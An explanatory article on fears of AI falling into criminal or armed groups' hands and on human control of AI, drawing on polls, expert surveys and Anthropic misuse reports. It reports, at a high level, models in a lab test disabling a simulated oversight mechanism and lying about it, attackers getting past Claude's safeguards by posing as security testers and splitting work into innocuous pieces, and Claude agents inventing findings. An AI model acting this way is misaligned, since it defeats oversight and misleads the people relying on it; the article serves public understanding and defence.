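# Fear of AI in criminal hands, and how people could keep control of future AI

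## What people mean by AI in criminal hands and by human control

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human intelligence, such as recognising a face, steering a drone or writing a computer program. Many people worry that criminals, terrorists or hostile armed groups will get hold of powerful AI, especially AI that armies build or could use. Many also ask whether humans can stay in control of AI systems as they become more capable. These concerns overlap, but they involve different failures, and a measure that works against one can do nothing about the other.

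### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one clear case, according to JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance*, which quotes the company, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human programmers to write steering software for missiles. Its members test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic saw no evidence that they had fielded a working weapon. Where Claude helped, it did what its users asked, so the danger came from the users.

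Loss of control, by contrast, means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily correct or stop it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science, describes a small laboratory example. Researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when the researchers confronted them, made false statements about what they had done. Because the instruction was extreme and the oversight was simulated, the result shows that such behaviour can occur but is little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

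Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They judged that the AI systems of late 2025 could not cause this, and found that experts disagreed widely about whether later ones will. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The looser sense is more useful for tracking real incidents because it also covers cases where owners lose control of a system for only a few hours.

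The distinction matters most when choosing remedies. Corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off, protects against loss of control but not against misuse, because an obedient system carries out a thief's orders as readily as its owner's. Passwords and background checks keep strangers out, but they don't help when a system goes wrong in the hands of its rightful owner. Misuse could also cause a loss of control because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a malicious person could instruct an AI system to undermine human control.

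### What counts as military AI

Some military AI is equipment made for war, such as autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet pre-set criteria. The letter excludes cruise missiles, as well as drones whose remote pilots make every targeting decision. Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. As of 2025, most military drones still needed a human operator.

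A decision-support system is less directly involved in the use of force. The software analyses data and recommends action, and a human formally decides. That decision can be a mere formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, as when an officer approves every recommendation within seconds.

Other AI becomes military through how people use it. Companies offer general-purpose models to the public, and a model that drafts letters can also debug rocket software. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. Many of them now work as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools, such as running code or using the internet. A commercial product can do the job of a decision-support system. JNS reported that in another of Anthropic's cases, an Iran-linked user had Claude collect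 public data and generate targeting recommendations against US Navy facilities in the Middle East.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes AI as dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, because some tasks that require intelligence are harmless and others are not. It gives the example of a parcel-delivery drone, which need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. Keeping military AI from criminals is therefore two rather different jobs. For dedicated weapons, it is partly a matter of guarding depots and controlling exports. General-purpose models have no depot to guard, so suppliers have to pick out hostile customers among their users. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people using the leading systems each week.

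### How AI can reach a criminal

The concern is mostly about non-state actors, meaning criminal gangs, terrorist groups, militias or individuals acting outside any government. The ways they could gain access to an AI system differ mainly in who ends up with the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run it. As long as the file stays on the supplier's computers, every request goes through them, and the supplier can apply safeguards, measures that limit who can use a model or what it will help with. One common safeguard is a classifier, a second, smaller system that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones.

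| Route | What the criminal gets | Can the supplier still cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The supplier's current model, safeguards included | Yes, once the supplier notices |
| Stolen or resold account | The same model under another customer's name | Yes, but one account at a time |
| Open-weight download | A private copy to run and alter | No |
| Stolen weights | A private copy of a closed model, possibly a frontier one | No |
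| Distillation | An imitation, usually weaker than the original | Only while the copying is going on |
| Insider | Whatever the insider can reach, from a password to the weights | Passwords yes, copied files no |
| Captured or diverted equipment | A working machine | Only if it has a remote lock or depends on the supplier's network |

Suppliers routinely close accounts for misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the findings to update the classifiers built into Claude. A ban ends access but does not undo earlier work, and JNS reported that the Yemeni cell had already built an offline simulation toolkit that did not rely on Claude. Before that, Claude's safeguards had blocked many of the cell's requests, but its members concealed the software's purpose and got part of their work through, according to Outlook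 India's *How A Yemen-Based Houthi Weapons Cell Used Claude To Develop Missile Software?*

A supplier may not know who is using a resold account. TryHackMe's *Anthropic reports data harvesting activity linked to Claude* describes proxy services that resell access in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one set of such operations involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. At that scale, losing one account presumably has little effect on the reseller.

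Anthropic says the users in that case were three Chinese AI laboratories that wanted material for distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Developers do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports Anthropic's complaint that an illicit copy has the abilities without the protections. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so. A criminal gang seems less likely than a rival laboratory to distill a model, since training takes money and skill and the gang could more easily wait and use someone else's copy.

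An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Small firms can build on these models, researchers can look for flaws in them, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But their release is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues write that removing a model from hosting sites deters casual users, yet anyone who has saved a copy can keep it and pass it on. Users can strip out the safeguards more easily than with a closed model, and the developer can neither monitor them nor make them install a fix. At the end of 2025 Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the gap stays that small, an ability that a supplier withholds today may be free to download fairly soon.

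Stealing a model's weights would remove even that delay. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could stop the best-equipped attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting weights from both cybercrime syndicates and insiders (employees or contractors with legitimate access), while others have made no public commitment. Insiders are hard to guard against because most defences are designed to stop outsiders.

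Software is easier to multiply than equipment, because a group that copies one file can make as many copies as its computers will run, while capturing a drone gives it only that drone. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that attackers may find hardware expensive, but that software and research findings spread easily, and other researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. A network link that lets the maker disable a captured machine also creates a danger. The worst case they described in this area was an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, which could lead to large-scale friendly fire or attacks on civilians without anyone capturing a weapon.

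How useful a route is to a criminal depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available. A model that repeats what is already in a library gives access but hardly any uplift. The Yemeni cell already had weapons hardware and technical expertise, Outlook India reported, and Claude supplied software engineering, which Anthropic considers a traditional bottleneck for small groups. Anthropic said the cases it published, including this one, were its most notable and novel, not typical misuse, according to an Associated Press report on WDBO.

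### Four questions about control

People who call for human control over AI may be asking who is allowed to use the system, which requests it will carry out, who can stop it, or who is responsible for the result.

Accounts, identity checks, export rules and locked doors control who may use a system. Most of the routes in the table bypass these controls. The controls also give no protection when an authorised user turns hostile.

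This is partly why suppliers try to limit which requests a system will carry out. They train the model to refuse some requests and put classifiers around it, so that one layer may catch what another misses. The limits depend on what is requested, not who requests it, so in principle they apply equally to stolen and legitimate accounts. But Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still got past them at a high rate.

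To stop an AI system, a person must notice the trouble in time, understand it and have the authority to act. Engineers use the term "human in the loop" for an arrangement in which someone reviews and approves each action before the system executes it. Weapons campaigners demand "meaningful human control", which means that a human must understand, decide on and be able to stop a use of force, not merely approve it. Governments still argue over what that would require in law. How well people can control an AI agent depends largely on where they deploy it. Bengio and colleagues name three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the agent can act through, and what permissions it has. Staff can easily switch off a customer-service chatbot, but switching off an agent that helps run a power grid may itself do damage. Supervisors may also be unable to judge a system's work.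 Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people or weaker systems check the work of more capable ones.

Responsibility for the result might fall on the developer, the owner, the operator or a commander, and sometimes nobody can find the person responsible. Brundage and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a cleaning robot slips in among a ministry's own robots of the same make, cleans for a while, then approaches the finance minister and explodes. Investigators trace it to a shop in Potsdam where someone paid in cash, but can trace it no further. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is also unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harm.

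People can have good control over a system in one respect and poor control in another. A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone use the model, and can no longer stop it or have much say over which requests it carries out. An autonomous weapon under a strict chain of command may have an authorised user and a commander who accepts responsibility, but still act too fast for either to step in.

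### How the fear became public

Early in the history of computing, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised the worry that machines might escape human direction. The best-known early statement of the fear of AI weapons in criminal hands was an open letter announced in July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) credits the idea for the letter to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He announced it with his colleague Toby Walsh, and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, helped to organise it. Communications of the ACM (2015) reported that Walsh wanted the letter to help advance the United Nations talks on such weapons.

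The signatories argued that if any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race is virtually inevitable. Because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or rare raw materials, they expected every significant military power to mass-produce them cheaply, and wrote that these weapons "will become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It would then be only a matter of time before the weapons appeared on the black market and in the hands of terrorists, dictators and warlords. The letter proposes a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, with the treaties against chemical and biological weapons as the precedent.

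This argument is mainly about rivalry between states, and terrorists enter only at the last step. The forecast about them holds only if the weapons become cheap and leak, and the signatories supported the claim about leaks with an analogy to a rifle but no data. Specialists still took the argument seriously. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, later reported 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 researchers.

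In November 2017 Russell and the institute made the same argument in *Slaughterbots*, a film drama of about eight minutes. It opens with an executive who sells palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill. He boasts that a $25 million order can kill half a city. Unknown parties then use the drones against members of Congress and student activists. The makers showed the film at the UN weapons talks in Geneva that month, and it drew over two million views on YouTube.

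Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, disputed it within weeks. He argued that small drones have countermeasures, some as simple as chicken wire, and that a ban would not stop terrorists from building crude robotic weapons themselves. Russell and three co-authors replied in January 2018 that such drones could still become weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker can launch as many as he likes, and that arms bans had a better historical record than Scharre allowed. They were partly discussing different threats. Scharre's point about home-made weapons concerns a lone group that builds its own, while the letter is about groups that buy weapons factories have already made by the million. A treaty could plausibly reduce factory production without stopping groups from building their own weapons.

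Scharre also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in February 2018 after a workshop at Oxford. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues widened the subject from weapons to deliberate harm of every kind, which they divided into digital, physical and political security. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and they left out accidents and arms races.

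*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mainly argues that AI would let more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets. It gives email fraud as an example. A message written for one particular victim works better than a generic one, but it takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between quality and quantity. Software that does the research and writing weakens that trade-off, and may even let attackers target people whose language they don't speak. The paper also expects new kinds of attack, such as drone swarms that no human team could steer, and attacks that are harder to trace. It offers its scenarios as illustrations, not as firm forecasts, and does not settle whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead in the long run.

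## What surveys of the public and of experts find

When asked to choose, Americans are more likely to name human misuse of AI than autonomous AI as the greater concern. The clearest evidence is the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. In it, 52% of adults chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

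*Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* (Al-Ahed News) reports that Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 US adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. Quinnipiac usually polls by telephone. In May, for example, its live interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers and spoke English or Spanish, depending on the respondent's preference (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The margin means that chance differences in who was reached would rarely shift a percentage by more than 3.5 points. The margin for a gap between two answers is larger, roughly 6 points here by the standard formula. The gap is 19 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The margin does not cover errors caused by question wording or by missing people who never answer the phone.

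The word "humans" in the question covers more than criminals. Some respondents may have had a foreign army, an AI company or their own government in mind. In a March survey by the polling firm Morning Consult for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 61% had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance without abusing it. Other respondents may have picked misuse because they doubt that AI can do anything by itself. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, in which 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that systems such as ChatGPT "can only do what humans tell them to do" and a third disagreed.

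People who chose misuse may also fear autonomous AI. In the same Quinnipiac interviews, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, far more than the 33% who put autonomous agents first. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The forced choice shows which fear people rank first but doesn't measure how strong it is, so the 52% who chose misuse could be terrified or only mildly uneasy.

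### What people want done

People are much less divided on remedies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it very or somewhat important that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems. Most respondents (86%) would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed such standards. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

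The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found something similar in October. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About as many wanted it to protect workers. It is easy to say yes to questions like this because they mention no drawback. The Quinnipiac question on standards is a better test because it does mention one. Gallup asked about a similar trade-off in 2025, and found that 80% would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% would put speed first. The demand for rules was therefore already strong before the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026.

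Some of the public's fear of AI may come from distrust of the companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI firms. A survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that in mid-October, after technology executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, two-thirds of Americans still thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

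### How the wording moves the numbers

In one month, headlines put the share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity at anywhere from a third to almost three-quarters. The ABC poll had the lowest figure and the Quinnipiac poll the highest. A poll for the news site Politico, in which the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online, fell between them. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the breakdown.

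| Source | Interviews (2026) | What respondents judged | Widely quoted share | Share giving the strongest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| The Blaze, on the Politico poll | 13–15 September | How likely AI was to destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk | 37% significant risk or almost certain |
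| The Pulse of NH, on the ABC poll | 9–13 October | How high the risk of human extinction was | 33% high risk | 33% high risk |

Most of the disagreement comes from which answers the headlines counted. The share of respondents giving the strongest answers ranges only from 33% to 38%, even though the questions and methods differed. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reaches a majority by including the 26% who chose "moderate risk", and it is hard to know what respondents mean by that. Somewhat over a third of Americans seem seriously worried about extinction. A larger group is uneasy, but its size depends on how the answer options are worded.

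A question with only two answers can hide this middle group. In 2025, Gallup asked whether AI is "just the latest" in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use to improve their lives, or is very different from earlier ones and threatens to harm humans and society. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports a split of 49% to 49%. But each option combines two claims, so neither fits someone who thinks AI is very different and will do a great deal of good, or someone who thinks it is an ordinary technology that does ordinary kinds of harm.

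When a survey asks about AI's harms and benefits separately, people can agree that it will have both, so either result quoted alone is accurate but incomplete. Eom and colleagues found that 69.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. Those shares add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both.

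People respond differently to a list of risks because they can compare them. When ABC's pollsters asked about several risks, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, ahead of lost jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and rising inequality (54%). Extinction came last. Hacking is the item closest to criminal use, but the wording doesn't specify whether a person gives the order, so the answers could equally reflect fear of agents that break into systems by themselves. The sample was good, with 2,545 adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits by random selection, though the pollsters asked only half of them several of the questions.

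AI ranks lower among people's worries when a survey also asks about everyday problems. Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,001 registered voters in March and found that 66% were extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86% about inflation, 81% about health care and 80% about petrol prices.

### How much recent news matters

The autumn polls followed an unusual run of AI news. AI agents had broken into another company's systems, a researcher had left Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents had followed news of those calls, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be a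 good thing.

The headlines may not explain these numbers, since answers to the questions that pollsters have repeated changed rather little. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. With 1,277 respondents, and assuming the August sample was of similar size, a 3-point change could easily be chance. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported 55% in March, which was 11 points higher than in April 2025. On this measure, opinion worsened before the summer incidents and changed little afterward.

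YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) drew a more dramatic conclusion from interviews on 18 to 21 September. Both conclusions could be right, because a person who already expected AI to do harm can become more frightened of it without changing her answer to a question about harm and good. News probably also changes which harm people think of first, so it is a little surprising that most people in the Quinnipiac poll still put human misuse first after weeks of stories about rogue agents. Quinnipiac did not report an earlier answer to the same question, so we can't tell from this poll whether the stories had narrowed the gap.

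### Weapons, terrorists and the missing question

There appears to be no good public poll on whether people fear that criminals or terrorists will steal or capture military AI. The nearest questions concern foreign attackers. In a Gallup survey, 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will use AI to attack the United States within twenty years, and 43% thought it very likely (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). In a Morning Consult poll of over 2,000 registered voters, 76% thought it likely that "foreign actors", a phrase that could include a terrorist group, would use AI to harm the country (MacKenzie, *Poll*). Neither survey question covered how the attackers would get the technology.

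The Fox News survey had separate questions about terrorism and AI. Attacks by Islamic terrorists worried 73% of voters and attacks by other terrorists worried 70%, both slightly more than AI did. These figures can't be combined to estimate how many voters fear terrorists using AI, because a voter may fear both without connecting them.

Pollsters have paid more attention to how the American military should use AI. In the Morning Consult survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 53% thought policy should definitely require a human operator to approve any use of lethal force by an AI-powered system, and another 20% said it probably should. Only 12% said no. Quinnipiac asked in March about using AI to select military targets, and a slight majority opposed it while 36% were in favour. Birnbaum notes that the interviews followed reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in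 operations in Venezuela and Iran. The answers may look different partly because the first question was about requiring human approval, while the reported wording of the second leaves open whether a person would approve the strike.

Support for restraint also depends on what rivals do. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports another Gallup poll, in which 48% opposed developing autonomous AI weapons and 39% supported it. Opinions changed when respondents were asked to imagine that another country was already working on such weapons. This fits the arms-race argument of the 2015 open letter, and it suggests that mentioning China in a poll question about a ban would change the result.

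Nearly all of this evidence is American. The best review of surveys, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), also concentrates on North America and Europe. It draws partly on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. The British public, like the American public, may be more concerned than optimistic about the effects of AI, though surveys vary. People in China and India are often more positive. Dreksler and colleagues warn against applying Western findings to other regions, and they describe the Global South as starkly underrepresented. This gap matters here because armed groups operate in many of the countries with the least polling.

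### How experts rank misuse

Experts also put misuse near the top, but by a smaller margin than the public polls might suggest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 international specialists in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's responses, and could then revise their own. This process removes disagreements based on misunderstandings and makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others.

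The panel rated 24 risks for the five years to late 2030 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with each expert judging only the risks within his or her expertise. Three risks tied at 3.49: people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks; competition that leads developers or states to rush out unsafe systems; and AI having dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or hacking, regardless of who or what uses them.

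On average, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are. They gave AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, about 17%. With practical, affordable countermeasures, the estimates fell to 12% and 9%. These are higher for misuse, but they don't settle whether misuse or loss of control is the greater risk, because the confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks alone runs from 15% to 27.5% and the categories overlap. For example, dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, could do harm through a criminal or through a system that nobody controls.

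Saeri and colleagues then let every expert pick three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of experts. That is about twice the 12.5% expected if the experts had picked at random, though nearly three-quarters of the panel left this risk out. The change of format again affected the rankings, with overreliance on AI placing eighth among the top concerns but only twentieth for severity.

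National security professionals were far more united. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of those surveyed, 72% placed "adversarial misuse" among the top three threats from advanced AI. Automated disinformation followed with 51%. Security weaknesses in AI systems and the gradual ceding of human agency to AI each had 39%. They collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, so the summer's incidents, most of which came out later, had little or no influence on the results.

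The result partly reflects who was surveyed. Some 87% of respondents serve or have served in the US government, many of them in the Defense Department, and their job is to think about adversaries. Many were thinking of states. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report particular concern that misuse could erode American technological superiority. The Institute for Security and Technology's web summary of the results, *AI and the Future of National Security*, reports that respondents were split over whether the main danger from biological and chemical weapons came from small non-state groups or state programmes. They agreed more about the direction of change. Among those who answered the cybersecurity questions, 68% named a lower barrier to entry as a main challenge, and 57% expected AI to favour attackers in the near term.

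The same people gave a median estimate of 33% for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%. The web summary misreports this as "33% expected that scenario to occur", treating a probability as a share of people. Nearly all of them (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

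These two expert surveys are not fully independent of each other or of the debate. Tkeshelashvili also co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of its co-authors sat on its panel. The Future of Life Institute, which helped to organise the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, supported the survey of security professionals. These ties don't make the answers wrong, but 111 people recruited by a think tank are not a random sample of their profession, and a margin of error can't correct for that.

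### Why a poll measures worry, not risk

How concerned people are about a danger depends on both how likely they think it is and how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1% may reasonably be very concerned about it. The 73% figure in the Quinnipiac poll is therefore compatible with nearly everyone thinking extinction unlikely. Most respondents also cannot observe how often criminals use AI or how well suppliers stop them. They rely on what they have read and heard, as everyone does about distant dangers, and answers from people who read the same story are not independent observations.

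Saeri and colleagues say that the experts' percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The percentages also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, and a very large cyberattack could conceivably cause such losses without killing anyone. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. In one such tournament, forecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%, while 17% of the Americans in the Politico poll thought it almost certain that AI will destroy humanity.

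## Documented use of commercial AI by criminals and armed groups

Records of what offenders have done are a better guide than polls about people's fears to how people misuse AI now. Many of the most detailed records come from AI suppliers, which can see what customers type into their systems. Suppliers and security researchers have caught extortionists, spies and a missile-building cell using commercial AI for serious work. In the best-documented computer break-ins, AI agents did most of the technical work, while people chose the victims and set the goals. So far, AI seems mainly to have reduced the time and skill needed for familiar crimes.

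Several of these cases come from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, they involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a case of distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards.

### A weapons cell in Yemen

According to Anthropic, the cell in northern Yemen was working on three programmes. One was a guided rocket that homes in on its target at the end of its flight. Another was a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The third was a family of missiles, including one that would release a hypersonic glider, which travels at more than five times the speed of sound.

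The cell used Claude Code, the version of Claude made for programming, to write the steering software. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The members set the goals, supplied the hardware and test-fired the rocket. They also spread the work over many sessions so that no single conversation would reveal its purpose.

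Only the guided rocket is known to have reached a field test. Within hours, the members came back to Claude to find out what had gone wrong, from which Anthropic infers that the test failed. The company then banned the accounts it could link to the cell and passed information to governments and other firms.

This is good evidence that a weapons cell wanted help from a commercial model and got some, but much weaker evidence of how far that help advanced the programmes, because nobody knows what the cell would have managed with human programmers or a different model. The failed launch doesn't show how much the model helped either, since the fault could have been in the software, the motor or something else. The 2,000-kilometre range was a goal, and Anthropic says it had only a limited view of the overall programme.

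Anthropic did not name the group. JNS concluded from the planned range that it was probably the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, and Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* drew the same conclusion. That is plausible, but both outlets relied on Anthropic's description, so neither confirms it independently. If they are right, the cell belonged to a movement that had already fired ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, so Claude may have made an existing programme cheaper or faster rather than giving missiles to a group that had none.

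Of the six cases of weapons-related work that Anthropic described, this one comes closest to the public fear of AI in the hands of an armed group. Four of the others involved people who apparently worked for Chinese or Russian defence institutions or their suppliers. In the remaining case, a small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to build software for a swarm of explosive drones. They designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. The team claimed to have Russian state funding, which Anthropic could not verify, and used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. The team's drones are closer to the home-made robotic weapons that Paul Scharre warned about in 2017 than to the mass-produced ones in the 2015 open letter.

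### A spying campaign carried out mostly by AI agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. Smith's *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’* (2025) reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

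The operators had built software around Claude that divided an attack into small jobs and gave them to many copies of the model. After a person entered a target, the copies surveyed its systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what they found. A person then decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Claude then collected passwords, worked out what each one opened and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the use of passwords on sensitive systems and made the final decision about what to take.

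Claude's training should have led it to refuse, so the operators deceived it. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing a client's defences, and each small job looked like routine technical work on its own. The deception worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, though the sustained activity eventually exposed it.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In an example of data theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The company based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which sometimes arrived several per second, faster than a person could type them.

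The 80% to 90% figure is a share of the labour, and people kept most of the control. They chose the targets and had to give permission before the agents broke in. Under this report's definitions, this was misuse because the agents did what their operators wanted.

The Claude agents often overstated their findings and sometimes invented them. They reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check their results. In 2025 Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

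Nearly all the hacking tools were free, open-source programs that security professionals use, and the group wrote little beyond the software that connected these tools to Claude. This made the method easy to copy. Anthropic predicted that it would spread, and that groups with less experience and money could run attacks on this scale.

### Extortionists linked to ShinyHunters

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it had investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. Its main criminal example is a set of operators it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it unless the companies pay. The operators used different tools and seemed to work separately, but Anthropic grouped them because their approaches and aims were similar.

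Most of the operators' break-ins began with a password or access key that they had stolen or found exposed. One French-speaking operator's system downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left in the code. Operators also telephoned employees and tricked them into granting access. Once inside, they typically gave an AI agent a broad goal, such as finding customer records, and let it choose the method. The agent examined the network, wrote and ran its own programs, and kept trying until it finished. Very often the operator didn't understand the system the agent was searching.

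AI helped attackers mainly by making them faster. After breaking into one software supplier, an affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of that work. These tokens let a program into an account without a password. In another case, it took about three hours to get from a developer's stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems.

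The operators stole over a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and put it on a public website to press the company for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, though they may not have copied them all. They also claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

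People still ran the extortion, deciding whom to threaten and how to sell what they had taken. The French-speaking operator ran an online shop for stolen card details at a web address that imitated the French national police. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

The affiliates also stole access to AI. When they found a victim's API key, a code that lets software use an AI model through the owner's account, they sometimes switched to it for their own attacks. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under the victim's name.

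Some criminals are also trying to get the most advanced models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that had extorted hotel-booking and financial companies before it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated aim was to use an unreleased version of Claude. The group obtained customers' keys, but Anthropic says every attempt to reach the unreleased model failed.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* and other press articles repeat many of these figures. The figures all come from Anthropic, so the articles are not additional evidence for them.

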